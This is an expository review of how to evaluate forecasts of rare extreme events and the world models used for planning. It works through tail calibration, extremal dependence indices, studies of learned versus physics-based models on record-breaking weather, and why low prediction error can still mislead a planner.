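Here (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With t = 5, the average score is 0.125 for M, 0.25 for D, 0.875 for G, 1.00 for E and 74.25 for the constant forecast of 10. The penalty is 75 for predicting 10 when the outcome is 0, and only 25 for predicting 0 when the outcome is 10. This score is consistent for the mean, but a user who fears misses more than false alarms would want the opposite weighting.

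### Tail calibration

A proper score combines how informative the probabilities are with how far a user can trust them. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, developed a way to check trustworthiness for extremes alone. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) distinguishes its two conditions as the occurrence of an extreme and its severity:

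- **Occurrence:** the outcome exceeds the threshold t as often as the forecasts imply. The evaluator divides the number of observed exceedances by the sum of the forecast probabilities. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts understated the risk.
- **Severity:** when the outcome does exceed t, it falls evenly across the part of the forecast distribution above t. The evaluator calculates [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)] for each exceedance and checks that the values are uniform between 0 and 1.

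The severity check uses only cases with an extreme, so a forecaster could pass it while doubling every probability of an extreme. The occurrence ratio would then fall to 0.5. Passing both checks still does not show skill, because a forecaster who always issued the correct long-run distribution would also pass. The occurrence ratio can also hide errors that cancel, such as too many warnings in summer and too few in winter.

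### Yes/no scores when events are very rare

Many warning services issue no probabilities, only a yes or a no. The evaluator then has the four counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives. Let H be the hit rate, hits / (hits + misses), and F the false-alarm rate, false alarms / (false alarms + correct negatives). Two common scores are:

Critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

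Peirce skill score = H − F

The critical success index ignores correct negatives, which matters when non-events are easy to forecast. Kubo, Den and Ishii (2017), in *Verification of operational solar flare forecast*, checked 5,844 daily forecasts by a Japanese warning centre. Forecasts of the strongest class of flare scored higher on the fraction correct than forecasts with a lower threshold, mainly because the strongest flares are very rare, but they scored lower on the critical success index.

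Both scores tend to fall towards zero as events become rarer, even for a good forecaster. Suppose the forecaster issues exactly as many warnings as there are events, and the hit rate is the fourth root of the event's frequency:

| Event frequency | Hit rate | Critical success index | Peirce skill score | EDI | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
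| 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

In the last row, the forecaster catches 10% of the events, whereas random warnings issued equally often would catch 0.01%. A critical success index of 0.05 makes that look like failure. The index also makes it hard to compare scores for different thresholds.

Ferro and Stephenson addressed this in 2011 with the extremal dependence index (EDI) and a symmetric version (SEDI), which compare the logarithms of the rates:

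EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] / [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)]

Random warnings have H = F and score 0 on both indices. If the number of warnings matches the number of events, F is close to the event frequency p when p is small. If H also shrinks as p^κ, the EDI approaches (1 − κ)/(1 + κ) instead of zero. In the table κ is 1/4, so the limit is 0.6. The indices therefore measure how slowly the hit rate falls as events become rarer. Kubo, Den and Ishii preferred the SEDI to the EDI and included it among the seven measures they proposed for yes/no solar flare forecasts.

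Neither the Peirce score nor the extremal indices prevent exaggeration. Suppose M adds 250 warnings, which catch its five missed events and produce 245 false alarms. Its Peirce score rises from 0.50 to 0.75, but the user's cost rises from 525 to 1,275, more than it would be with no forecast. Baggio and Muzy note that, with calibrated probabilities, the Peirce score is highest when the forecaster warns whenever the probability exceeds the event's long-run frequency, here 1%. That threshold suits a user for whom a miss costs 100 times as much as a warning, but for this user a miss costs only 20 times as much.

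After the change, the EDI would be 1, its maximum, however many false alarms there were, because H = 1 makes ln H zero. Without the extra warnings, M has no false alarms, so F is zero and ln F is undefined, but the EDI approaches 1 as F approaches zero. Before comparing forecasters on these indices, an evaluator should therefore adjust their warning thresholds so that warnings are as common as events. The World Meteorological Organization's guidance for tropical cyclone forecasts lists the four counts as mandatory and the EDI as recommended. Readers can work out the cost from the counts.

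### HRES and learned models on record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three learned weather models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. They tested the models on weather more extreme than nearly all the learned models' training data. A record was a temperature or wind speed beyond the most extreme value for that grid cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. The values came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which the learned models had trained. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside the Antarctic region.

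Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, and all three learned models had a lower RMSE than HRES for wind at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

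Zhang and colleagues knew that choosing cases by their outcome raises the forecaster's dilemma, and they ran three further checks.

They first selected only the cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES again had the lower RMSE, although on a much smaller set of cases. Requiring both forecasts weakens their claim that this approach avoids the dilemma completely. A calibrated GraphCast would be right on average across all the cases where it predicted a record. But if HRES has any information that GraphCast lacks, keeping only the cases where HRES agreed selects hotter weather, which makes GraphCast look too cool.

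They next plotted precision (the share of predicted records that happened) against recall (the share of observed records that the model predicted). They shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down to compare precision at the same recall. HRES had the better curve for all three kinds of record. This is their strongest evidence, because shifting the forecasts largely compensates for a model that is merely too cautious.

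Finally, they converted forecasts and outcomes into ones and zeros for record and no record, and correlated them. HRES had the highest correlation.

The precision-recall and correlation checks are both weakened because the main comparison scored the learned models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, its estimate of the current weather. The analysis contained 170,136 heat records, slightly more than ERA5, but its 109,155 cold records were more than three times ERA5's total, and its 338,235 wind records were six times ERA5's total. High precision is easier to achieve when events are more common, so the precision-recall curves for cold and wind favour HRES. When Zhang and colleagues scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same analysis as HRES, HRES still had the lowest RMSE on records.

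The number of records also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, but their confidence bands do not appear to allow for it, so the agreement between the 2018 and 2020 results is more reassuring than the width of the bands.

### A mean against one possible course of the weather

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was unfair. A learned model trained on squared error estimates the mean, which is rarely extreme, while HRES reports one possible course of the weather, which can be. They argue that HRES's advantage on records reflects this difference and does not show that HRES is the better forecast. Of the three learned models, only GraphCast was trained on squared error. Pangu-Weather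 and Fuxi were trained on absolute error, so they aim at the median, which is also rarely extreme.

The argument is partly right, but a forecast doesn't do better on records just because it is a single run. The table compares three forecasters of a normally distributed outcome with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first reports the mean given its information, which here is also the median. The second draws a random outcome from the distribution implied by the same information. The third has slightly less information than the first, but its forecasts vary as much as the outcomes do.

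| Forecaster | Correlation | MSE, all cases | Average forecast when the outcome is 4 | MSE when the outcome is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.10 | 3.61 | 0.24 |
| Random draw | 0.90 | 0.20 | 3.61 | 0.34 |
| Realistic variability | 0.94 | 0.12 | 3.76 | 0.17 |

The random draw does worse than the mean even on extremes, because it adds noise without moving the average forecast closer to the outcome. The forecaster with realistic variability does worse than the mean overall but better on extremes, as HRES did. So HRES could be more accurate than GraphCast on records with less information, but it would still need more than a random draw has. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the ECMWF ensemble average for more than 80% of records, while a randomly chosen member would be above it only about half the time. HRES either had extra information, perhaps from its finer resolution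 and unperturbed starting conditions, or ran warmer than the ensemble.

In the same example, the mean forecaster has no cap, yet its shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome, at about 0.1 for each unit. This weakens an inference by Zhang and colleagues, who take the nearly proportional growth of the errors as a sign that learned models have a soft cap near the most extreme weather in their training data. A hard cap would add a full degree of error for each extra degree of heat. Retraining the models without the extreme events would be a more direct test.

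### Rescoring the same forecasts

Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study that scored one set of forecasts in several ways. It compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, another learned model. It used forecasts for 2022, the same definition of a record and one set of outcomes for all four models.

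HRES tended to be best on scores restricted to observed records, while the learned models were generally better on weighted scores that included every case. HRES predicted records more often, and false alarms dominated its scores. The learned models predicted too few records, and misses dominated theirs. Restricted squared error leaves out false alarms, which favours HRES. Taggart's weighted squared error penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, which favours the learned models.

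Biegert and colleagues also split each average score into parts:

Average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast of the average outcome. The other two parts come from replacing each model's forecasts with the best non-decreasing function of them. Discrimination is how much better these corrected forecasts score than the constant forecast, and miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the corrected ones. The models differed mainly in miscalibration. This weakens the claim that HRES was much better at telling when records would happen, although the precision-recall curves came from different years and some different models.

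An earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), tried to remove miscalibration from the comparison. It added a threshold weight to the potential CRPS, which Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*. This method converts every single-number forecast into a distribution, choosing the distributions that minimise the CRPS under the rule that a higher forecast must give a higher distribution. It is a counterpart for distributions of the potential skill in Murphy's decomposition. The 2026 study compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on a coarse 1.5-degree grid, using 2020 forecasts of pressure and rainfall as well as temperature and wind. The learned models, particularly GraphCast and Fuxi, were the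 most informative about extremes in most settings, including records.

The word "potential" matters because the method fits the conversion to the same 702 forecasts per grid cell that it scores. If the year's only record falls on the day with the highest forecast, the fitted distribution can put all its probability on the right value even if the original forecast was 5 degrees too low, a correction nobody could have made beforehand. The distributions contain only values that occurred in the fitting data, so a conversion fitted to a cell's weather from 1979 to 2017 would give any later record zero probability. The study shows that the learned models put the days in a more useful order, but not that a forecaster could have turned that order into good probabilities of unprecedented weather.

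### Comparing ensembles

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem of converting single forecasts by testing models that already produce ensembles. WeatherGen is an operational version of GenCast, a learned weather model, and WeatherNext 2 trained on the CRPS. Both competed with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. A further competitor was the ECMWF ensemble after a statistical correction fitted to 2018 and 2019. The thresholds came from 1979–2017, and every case counted towards the Brier score and twCRPS. At 72 hours, the results for record heat were:

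| Forecast | Brier skill against the ECMWF ensemble | Observed records / expected records |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 14% | 0.72 |
| ECMWF ensemble | 0% | 1.48 |

The 90% interval for WeatherNext 2's Brier skill was 23–26%, from resampling five-day blocks. Its twCRPS skill was 22–24% at every threshold, so it was also better at predicting how hot the extremes were. But weather services usually correct their ensembles before issuing forecasts, so the corrected ensemble is a fairer comparison. WeatherNext 2's Brier score was about 12% lower than the corrected ensemble's (1 − 0.76/0.86), half its advantage over the uncorrected one.

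Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of observed records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. But this measure rewards exaggeration because it uses only observed records. The corrected ECMWF ensemble did as well as WeatherNext 2, at 9–16%, even though it predicted records too often and had a clearly worse Brier score. The tail calibration results are better evidence that the original ECMWF ensemble understated the risk, because its occurrence ratio of 1.48 also includes cases where no extreme occurred.

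The choice of dataset to score forecasts against matters more for records than for ordinary weather. In 2022 ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. For their main results, Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts against the operational analysis, on which developers had tuned the learned models. Against ERA5, the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, and the learned models did at 84 hours.

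Weather stations offer a partly independent check because no learned model trained directly on their data, although both ERA5 and the operational analysis use these observations. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier skill for records of 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen had 7% and 16%. The learned ensembles still scored better, but by less than in the main results. Even with the learned ensembles, about half of the station records were hotter than every member.

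### How far the results conflict

| Study | Learned models | Opponent | Weather and year | Better on records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Fuxi | HRES | Heat, cold and wind, 2018 and 2020 | HRES |
| Biegert and colleagues (June) | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Fuxi, after conversion | HRES, after conversion | Temperature, wind, pressure and rain, 2020 | Learned models in most settings |
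| Biegert and colleagues (October) | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora | HRES | Heat, cold and wind, 2022 | Depends on the score |
| Wessel and colleagues | WeatherGen, WeatherNext 2 | ECMWF ensemble | Heat, 2022 | Learned models, except at some lead times against ERA5 |

Most of these findings are compatible. GraphCast's raw temperature forecasts underestimated record heat in 2020, and HRES was the better guide to how hot record-breaking days became. This underestimation is a real defect for users who cannot correct the forecast. But the studies by Biegert and colleagues suggest that, despite it, GraphCast contained at least as much information as HRES about when a record was likely.

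Wessel and colleagues make a good case that users who needed probabilities for heat in 2022 would have done better with the learned ensembles. Their result does not overturn Zhang's, because they compared different learned models with a different benchmark. They acknowledge that learned models may still have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data, and that ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble.

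The case for learned ensembles is much less certain for wind and cold because Wessel and colleagues did not test them. Temperature varies smoothly over large areas, whereas peak winds can be very local. A service that issues storm warnings would need to repeat the ensemble comparison for wind, preferably at weather stations and with its own penalties for misses and false alarms.

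## Testing whether prediction error tracks the quality of plans

Unlike a weather forecast, a planner's predictions affect what happens next, because the planner carries out the plan with the best predicted outcome. Errors that make bad plans look good therefore matter far out of proportion to how often they occur.

The 1,000 cases in the rare-event example can also represent 1,000 plans available to a robot, with each outcome being the reward that plan would earn. Ten plans would earn 10 each, and the other 990 would earn nothing. The robot picks the plan with the highest forecast reward.

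| Forecaster | MSE | MAE | Rank correlation | Forecast for the chosen plan | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (misses half the events) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 10 | 10 |
| D (predicts 3 at every event) | 0.49 | 0.07 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| E (predicts 20 at every event) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| G (one false alarm of 30) | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 30 | 0 |

M, D and E all lead the planner to one of the ten good plans, even though E has the highest MSE. G has the lowest MAE and a rank correlation of 0.95, but the planner picks G's one false alarm and earns nothing.

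### Why planners pick overvalued plans

Suppose 0.1% of plans are greatly overvalued, independently of one another. The probability that a set of N plans includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 1% for 10 plans, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. If an overvalued plan looks better than every good one, a planner comparing the set will pick it. An agent that plans five times, comparing 1,000 new plans each time, then has a 99% chance of picking an overvalued plan at least once. A test on randomly chosen plans would find the same error in only 1 of 1,000 cases on average.

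The direction of the error matters too. If G had predicted −30 for that worthless plan instead of 30, its MSE and MAE would have been the same, but the planner would not have chosen it. Undervaluing a plan does harm only when no equally good plan is left to choose.

Ordinary prediction errors are enough to make a planner overvalue the plan it chooses, and rare large errors make this worse. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a planner that minimises a predicted cost, which equals the real cost plus an error. If N plans are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the chosen plan looks better than it is by about σ√(2 ln N), a bias known as the optimizer's curse. For 1,000 plans the formula gives 3.7σ, slightly above the exact average of 3.2σ. For ten plans the exact average is 1.5σ, so comparing 100 times as many plans roughly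 doubles the overvaluation. It grows much faster with heavy-tailed errors. If the tail index α is 3, the largest error grows roughly as N^(1/3), so 100 times as many plans make it about 4.6 times as large.

Real planners do not draw their plans independently. Most of the experiments below use the cross-entropy method, which draws a few hundred action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted outcomes, draws new sequences near them and repeats. Similar sequences tend to have similar errors, so N sequences give fewer than N independent chances of a large error. But once the method finds a region that the model overvalues, it draws more and more sequences there.

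Lambert, Amos and colleagues described the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Developers train a model to predict well, but they need it to rank actions by the reward that follows, and accurate prediction does not guarantee a good ranking. In *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), Wang, Fan and Huang describe *Imperfect World Models Are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty and colleagues, 2026) as a study of when a planner can still exploit an imperfect model safely. In their own work, they ask whether it matters which parts of a prediction contain the error.

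### Error in the parts that matter to the plan

Wang and colleagues built a small simulated world in which they knew which variables mattered. An agent on an 8×8 grid must pick up a key, open the only door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter to the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour, a flickering light and two moving distractors, and affect neither the reward nor the first six.

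Their measure, decision-relevant prediction error, is a weighted squared error over H predicted steps:

Error = average of (1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)²

Here ŝₜⱼ and sₜⱼ are the predicted and true values of variable j at step t, H is 10, and the weight wⱼ is zero for irrelevant variables. Giving all twelve variables the same weight turns the formula into the total error. The weights for the six relevant variables can reflect how much the value of the best plan depends on each one, but equal weights worked just as well.

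They made 48 models by adding normally distributed noise to the true next state, in different amounts for the relevant and irrelevant variables. They also trained seven neural networks. The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of error and the planner's success rate. A useful error measure should have a correlation close to −1.

| Models | Number | Total error | Decision-relevant error |
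|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55 | −0.25 | −0.84 |
| Noise added by design | 48 | −0.32 | −0.98 |
| Learned | 7 | +0.43 | +0.43 |

Two of the noise models had total errors of 0.151 and 0.152. The agent reached the goal in 97% of episodes with the first, whose noise was all in the irrelevant variables, and in 37% with the second, whose noise was mostly in the relevant ones.

Part of this result follows from the design, because the planner reads only the six relevant variables and noise in the others cannot affect it. The figure of −0.25 also depends on how much irrelevant noise Wang and colleagues chose to add. If they had varied only the relevant noise, total error would have ranked the models almost perfectly. The experiment shows that total error can be a bad guide to the quality of plans, but it doesn't measure how bad a guide it is for the models people train in practice.

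Two other results are more surprising. The success rate did not fall steadily as the relevant noise grew:

| Noise per step, in grid cells | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 97% |
| 0.15 | 93% |
| 0.20 | 85% |
| 0.25 | 69% |
| 0.30 | 46% |
| 0.35 | 37% |

The planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest cell, so small errors usually disappear. Reducing errors that are already this small does not improve the plans, but the same reduction can improve many plans when the errors are just large enough to change the cell.

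The relevant variables also depend on the task. Wang and colleagues added a second task in which the colour shows which of two cells is the goal, and the other cell is a hazard. They compared a model with noise on the colour (total error 0.310) and one with noise on the flickering light (total error 0.333). Both succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the new task, the model with noise on the colour fell to 82% despite its lower total error, while the other stayed at 97%.

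To use the measure, an evaluator must therefore know which variables matter. When Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the weights from data, about 40% of the weight went to irrelevant variables, and the score was no better than total error. Adding only colour to the list of relevant variables weakened the correlation for the 48 noise models from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant variables did no harm, but only because the noise affected all six equally.

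These experiments show only that it matters where the error falls. They did not test rare large errors, because the noise was normally distributed and occurred at every step.

### A missed event that ruled out every good plan

Another model in the same paper did fail because of a rare event. Wang and colleagues trained it on 12,000 steps of random movement, which rarely takes the agent to the key, so the data contained very few pickups.

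The variable for carrying the key is 1 if the agent has it and 0 if not. The badly trained model's average squared error on this variable was 0.070. A model trained on a mix of expert and random moves had a higher average, 0.080, yet the standard version of that model reached the goal in 75% of episodes. The average did not reveal the badly trained model's large error at pickup, where it predicted 0.19 instead of 1, for a squared error of 0.67. If one step in 1,000 were a pickup, an error of that size would add less than 0.001 to the average.

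The predicted door opens only if the carrying variable is above 0.5. In the model's predictions, picking up the key never raised it that high, so the door stayed shut and every plan that led through the wall was predicted to fail. The agent wandered near the wall for all 60 steps and never reached the goal. The model's total error was about the same as that of noise models with a success rate of 97%.

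This model undervalued every good plan because they all required the same pickup, whereas G overvalued one bad plan. Decision-relevant error could not reveal the problem because, like total error, it averages over steps, so the evaluator had to measure the error at the pickup itself.

The zero may slightly exaggerate the damage, because Wang and colleagues tested this model without the random noise they added to their other learned models' predictions during planning. Without that noise, the agent tended to go round in circles. The missed pickup is still enough to explain why no plan through the door ever looked worthwhile.

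The seven learned models in the table were trained on mixed data, and neither error measure ranked them correctly by success rate. Both measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so models with more error did better, if anything. In the clearest case, a model trained only on the relevant variables had the lowest error on both measures but a success rate of 4%, because its predictions drifted away from anything in its training data once the planner fed them back into it. Training that put more weight on pickups and door openings gave the best success rate, 79% against 75% for ordinary training, but with standard errors of 7 and 3 points, the difference could be chance. Seven models are too few to show that the measure fails in general, but its strong correlation comes almost entirely from models whose errors Wang and colleagues designed.

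### Errors shared by all plans

G's error misled the planner because it affected only one plan. If a model overvalues every plan by the same amount, the ranking does not change. The table compares two invented models on three plans.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | MSE | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | | 3 |
| Model A | 11 | 12 | 13 | 100 | 3 |
| Model B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 1 |

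Model A has the higher MSE but leads to the best plan, and model B leads to the worst. To separate the two kinds of error, write eⱼ for the error on plan j and ē for the average error over all plans from the same starting point. The squared error then splits exactly, by the same algebra that separates bias from the rest of MSE:

MSE = ē² + average of (eⱼ − ē)²

The first term is the error that all plans share, and it accounts for all of A's error. The second is the error that differs between plans, and it accounts for all of B's.

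*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this split to latent world models. These models compress each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predict the next latent state instead of the next image. The planner picks the plan whose predicted latent state is closest to the latent state of a goal image.

With this kind of planner, a shared error can change which plan looks best. If the goal is at 0 on a line, a plan that ends at 1 is closer than one that ends at −2. But if the model predicts both endpoints 2 units too high, the predictions are 3 and 0, and the second plan looks perfect. If it predicts both 2 units too low, the predictions are −1 and −4, and the first plan still looks better, so the effect of a shared error depends on its direction as well as its size.

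Min and colleagues tested four types of model on four simulated tasks, in all 16 combinations. For each task, they executed 300 action sequences from each of 256 starting points and had all four models predict the outcomes of those same sequences. They then used the real outcomes to correct either the shared error or the action-specific error, and measured how well each model ranked the sequences and how good its top 30 were.

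The shared error was the larger part of MSE in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, correcting the smaller, action-specific part improved both the ranking and the top 30 more than correcting the shared part did, even though it left more error. In the other ten combinations, at least one of the comparisons was inconclusive. Correcting the shared part did not clearly lead to better decisions than correcting the action-specific part in any of the 16.

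The contrast was sharpest for the model DINO-WM on a robot-arm task. In an earlier sample of 64 starting points, 92% of its squared error was shared. Removing the shared error hardly changed the rank correlation with real outcomes, which went from 0.633 to 0.635. Removing the other 8% instead raised it to 0.836.

The comparison is not quite fair, as Min and colleagues acknowledge, because the shared correction uses one true average for each starting point, while the action-specific correction uses the true outcome of every sequence. The comparison shows which error does more harm, but not which would be easier to reduce. The sequences also all came from searches with another model, LeWorldModel, so the four models were not tested on the plans that their own errors would favour most. The test therefore probably understates the harm from action-specific errors in actual use.

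In a separate study in the same paper, however, correcting the shared error improved results on two tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and moving the robot arm. That study used LeWorldModel itself and executed the average of the 30 best action sequences. Its models, starting points and measure of success all differed from those in the main study, so it is unclear why the results disagree.

There is also no good evidence yet that training on action differences improves plans. Min and colleagues did 72 training runs with six objectives and tested three of the objectives with a planner in simulation. One of the three cut the action-specific error for the robot arm by 8%, but the planner's success rate was 2.3 percentage points lower than with ordinary training (interval −8.1 to +3.5). The intervals for the other comparisons between the new objectives and ordinary training also included zero.

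Training on squared error can also make actions look too much alike. Let g be the size of the predicted differences between plans divided by the size of the real ones, and c the agreement in their direction, from −1 to 1. The action-specific error, as a fraction of the real variation between plans, is then:

Q = (1 − c²) + (g − c)²

This has the same form as Murphy's decomposition, with c in place of the correlation and g in place of s_f/s_o. As with rainfall forecasts, a model that predicts directions inaccurately can reduce its error by damping its predictions. On the block-pushing task, fine-tuning with squared error lowered g from 0.71 to 0.25 over long predictions but did not clearly improve direction.

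The problem is more extreme when comparing MSE between latent models, because each model has its own units. When Min and colleagues removed the part of LeWorldModel's training that keeps latent states apart, prediction MSE fell by four orders of magnitude, but success also fell on every task.

The study concerns how error is distributed across plans, but it did not test whether a few very large errors were responsible. Its main measures were a rank correlation over 300 sequences and an average over 30, and neither would reveal one overvalued plan.

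### Accurate one-step predictions and distant goals

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced LeWorldModel on a simple task, moving a point between two rooms through a door. He compared the released model with two of his own on the same 50 episodes. Near goals were 25 recorded frames ahead and far goals were 100, and the agent had 50 steps to reach either. Prediction error is given as a ratio to the error of a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, so 1 minus that ratio is a skill score.

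| Model | One-step error | Success, near goals | Success, far goals | Average final distance from far goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early model | 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 40.5 |
| Released model | 0.41 | 84% | 12% | 122.5 |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 116.6 |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 111.1 |

For near goals, planning succeeded more often with models that had lower prediction error. For far goals, planning worked much better with the least accurate model than with the other two. With those two, the agent reached the goal more often than it did with random actions, but finished farther from it on average. The average distance reflects how far the agent overshot when it failed, which the success rate doesn't measure.

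More time (150 steps) made a large difference only to the least accurate model, raising its success rate from 54% to 80%. The released model reached 14% and the corrected one 26%. Singh suggests that a more accurate model may push the planner towards extreme actions, but he did not test this.

Accuracy may not be the cause. The two more accurate models used three past frames and the other used one, and the effects of the two differences can't be separated with only three models. Each model was also trained only once. The results are a good reason to doubt one-step error as a way of choosing a model for long plans, but they don't show that better prediction makes plans worse. They also don't show that rare errors were the cause, because the overshooting was systematic.

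### Search failures and scoring failures

A planner can produce a bad plan even when its world model is right, because it may never have tried a good plan that its predictions would have favoured. Jia and colleagues call this a search failure. In a scoring failure, a plan that the planner tried has a predicted score at least as good as that of a plan known to work.

To tell search failures from scoring failures, the researchers score a known solution with the planner's own cost function, which measures the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal. If the known solution gets a lower cost than every plan the planner tried, the search failed. Otherwise, the scoring failed. This result depends on the known solution and on the plans recorded, so labeling a case a search failure does not prove that a longer search would succeed.

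| Task | Model | Search failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) | DINO-WM | 29 | 34 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) | JEPA-WM | 23 | 28 |
| Passing through a door in a wall | DINO-WM | 19 | 25 |
| Robot-arm tasks (Metaworld) | DINO-WM | 0 | 67 |

JEPA-WM's failures on Metaworld were also all scoring failures. The cost function itself was sound there. When Jia and colleagues computed it from the real outcomes of DINO-WM's plans, a success had a lower cost than a failure 94% of the time (an AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing). When they computed it from the predicted outcomes, the AUROC was 0.54. Within a single task, it ranked 98% of success-failure pairs correctly with real outcomes, but only 25% with predicted ones. Guessing would have ranked half of them correctly. We would expect a result well below that if the planner had chosen plans whose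 prediction errors made them look better than they were.

In all 68 tasks where the plan with the lowest predicted cost failed, the real cost was higher than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3. This is limited evidence that the planner exploited the model's errors, because it comes only from failures, which are more likely to have turned out worse than predicted. The comparison with known solutions is more convincing. The model predicted a cost of 0.58 for these solutions, whose real cost was zero, and only 0.32 for the plans that the planner chose.

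A larger search can test whether predicted cost tracks real cost without a known solution. With four times as many candidates, the planner found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 Metaworld tasks. But the changes in predicted and real cost were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of −0.10 for DINO-WM and −0.02 for JEPA-WM. On PushT, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.24. The difference between the two environments was clear for DINO-WM but not for JEPA-WM. With the larger search, DINO-WM's successes rose from 62 to 70 of 96 episodes on PushT but did not improve on Metaworld, where they went from 45 to 43 of 112 tasks.

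Jia and colleagues then gave the planner only plans from human or scripted demonstrations. In 95% of 168 new Metaworld tasks, at least one of 30 such plans worked. The plan DINO-WM chose worked in 50% of tasks, compared with 45% for a random choice. Averaging the 30 plans, without any world model, solved 127 of the tasks, or 76%. But without information about where the robot's hand should end up, averaging solved 13.

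The type of failure depends on the model as well as the task, so a planner tested with one model may fail in a different way with another. When Jia and colleagues degraded DINO-WM by storing each number in its prediction network with only 4 bits, the share of scoring failures on PushT rose from 22% to 91%.

In these experiments, planners selected plans that prediction errors made look better than they were, but the results do not show that those errors were rare. On Metaworld, the errors were large compared with the differences between plans, and the paper's theory assumes thin tails. Rare, very large errors would be harder to find in a small test and would do more damage once the planner searched enough plans to encounter them.

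### A procedure for testing a planner's world model

The evidence does not support using any single prediction score in place of testing plans. An evaluator choosing between world models can take four steps.

1. **Fix the planner and the task.** Use the same search method, number of plans, planning depth, goals and time limit for every model. These choices can matter more than the model. Singh took one set of 50 episodes and changed how the goals were chosen, and the released model's success rate fell from 84% to 8%, even though the agent had three times as many steps. The 55 gridworld models do not quite meet this standard, because the planner looked four moves ahead with the noise models and two with the learned ones.

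2. **Score critical events separately.** List the events on which a plan depends, such as picking up a key, and the ones it must avoid, such as a collision. Report the number of each in the test data and the error at those moments. Include cases in which the model predicts an event that does not happen, because a planner will seek out false rewards. If the test data contain too few events, collect more on purpose. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar audit.

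3. **Compare the ranking of plans.** Restore the same starting point, execute a range of plans from it, and compare their predicted and real results. Include the plan that each model's own planner chose and, if possible, a known solution. A rank correlation is not enough. If a model puts 1,000 plans in perfect order except that it moves the worst one to the top, the rank correlation is 1 − 6/1,001, or 0.994, and the planner picks the worst plan. The evaluator should also report how much worse the chosen plan was than the best one available. Repeating the comparison with a larger search will show whether the real results improve along with the predicted ones.

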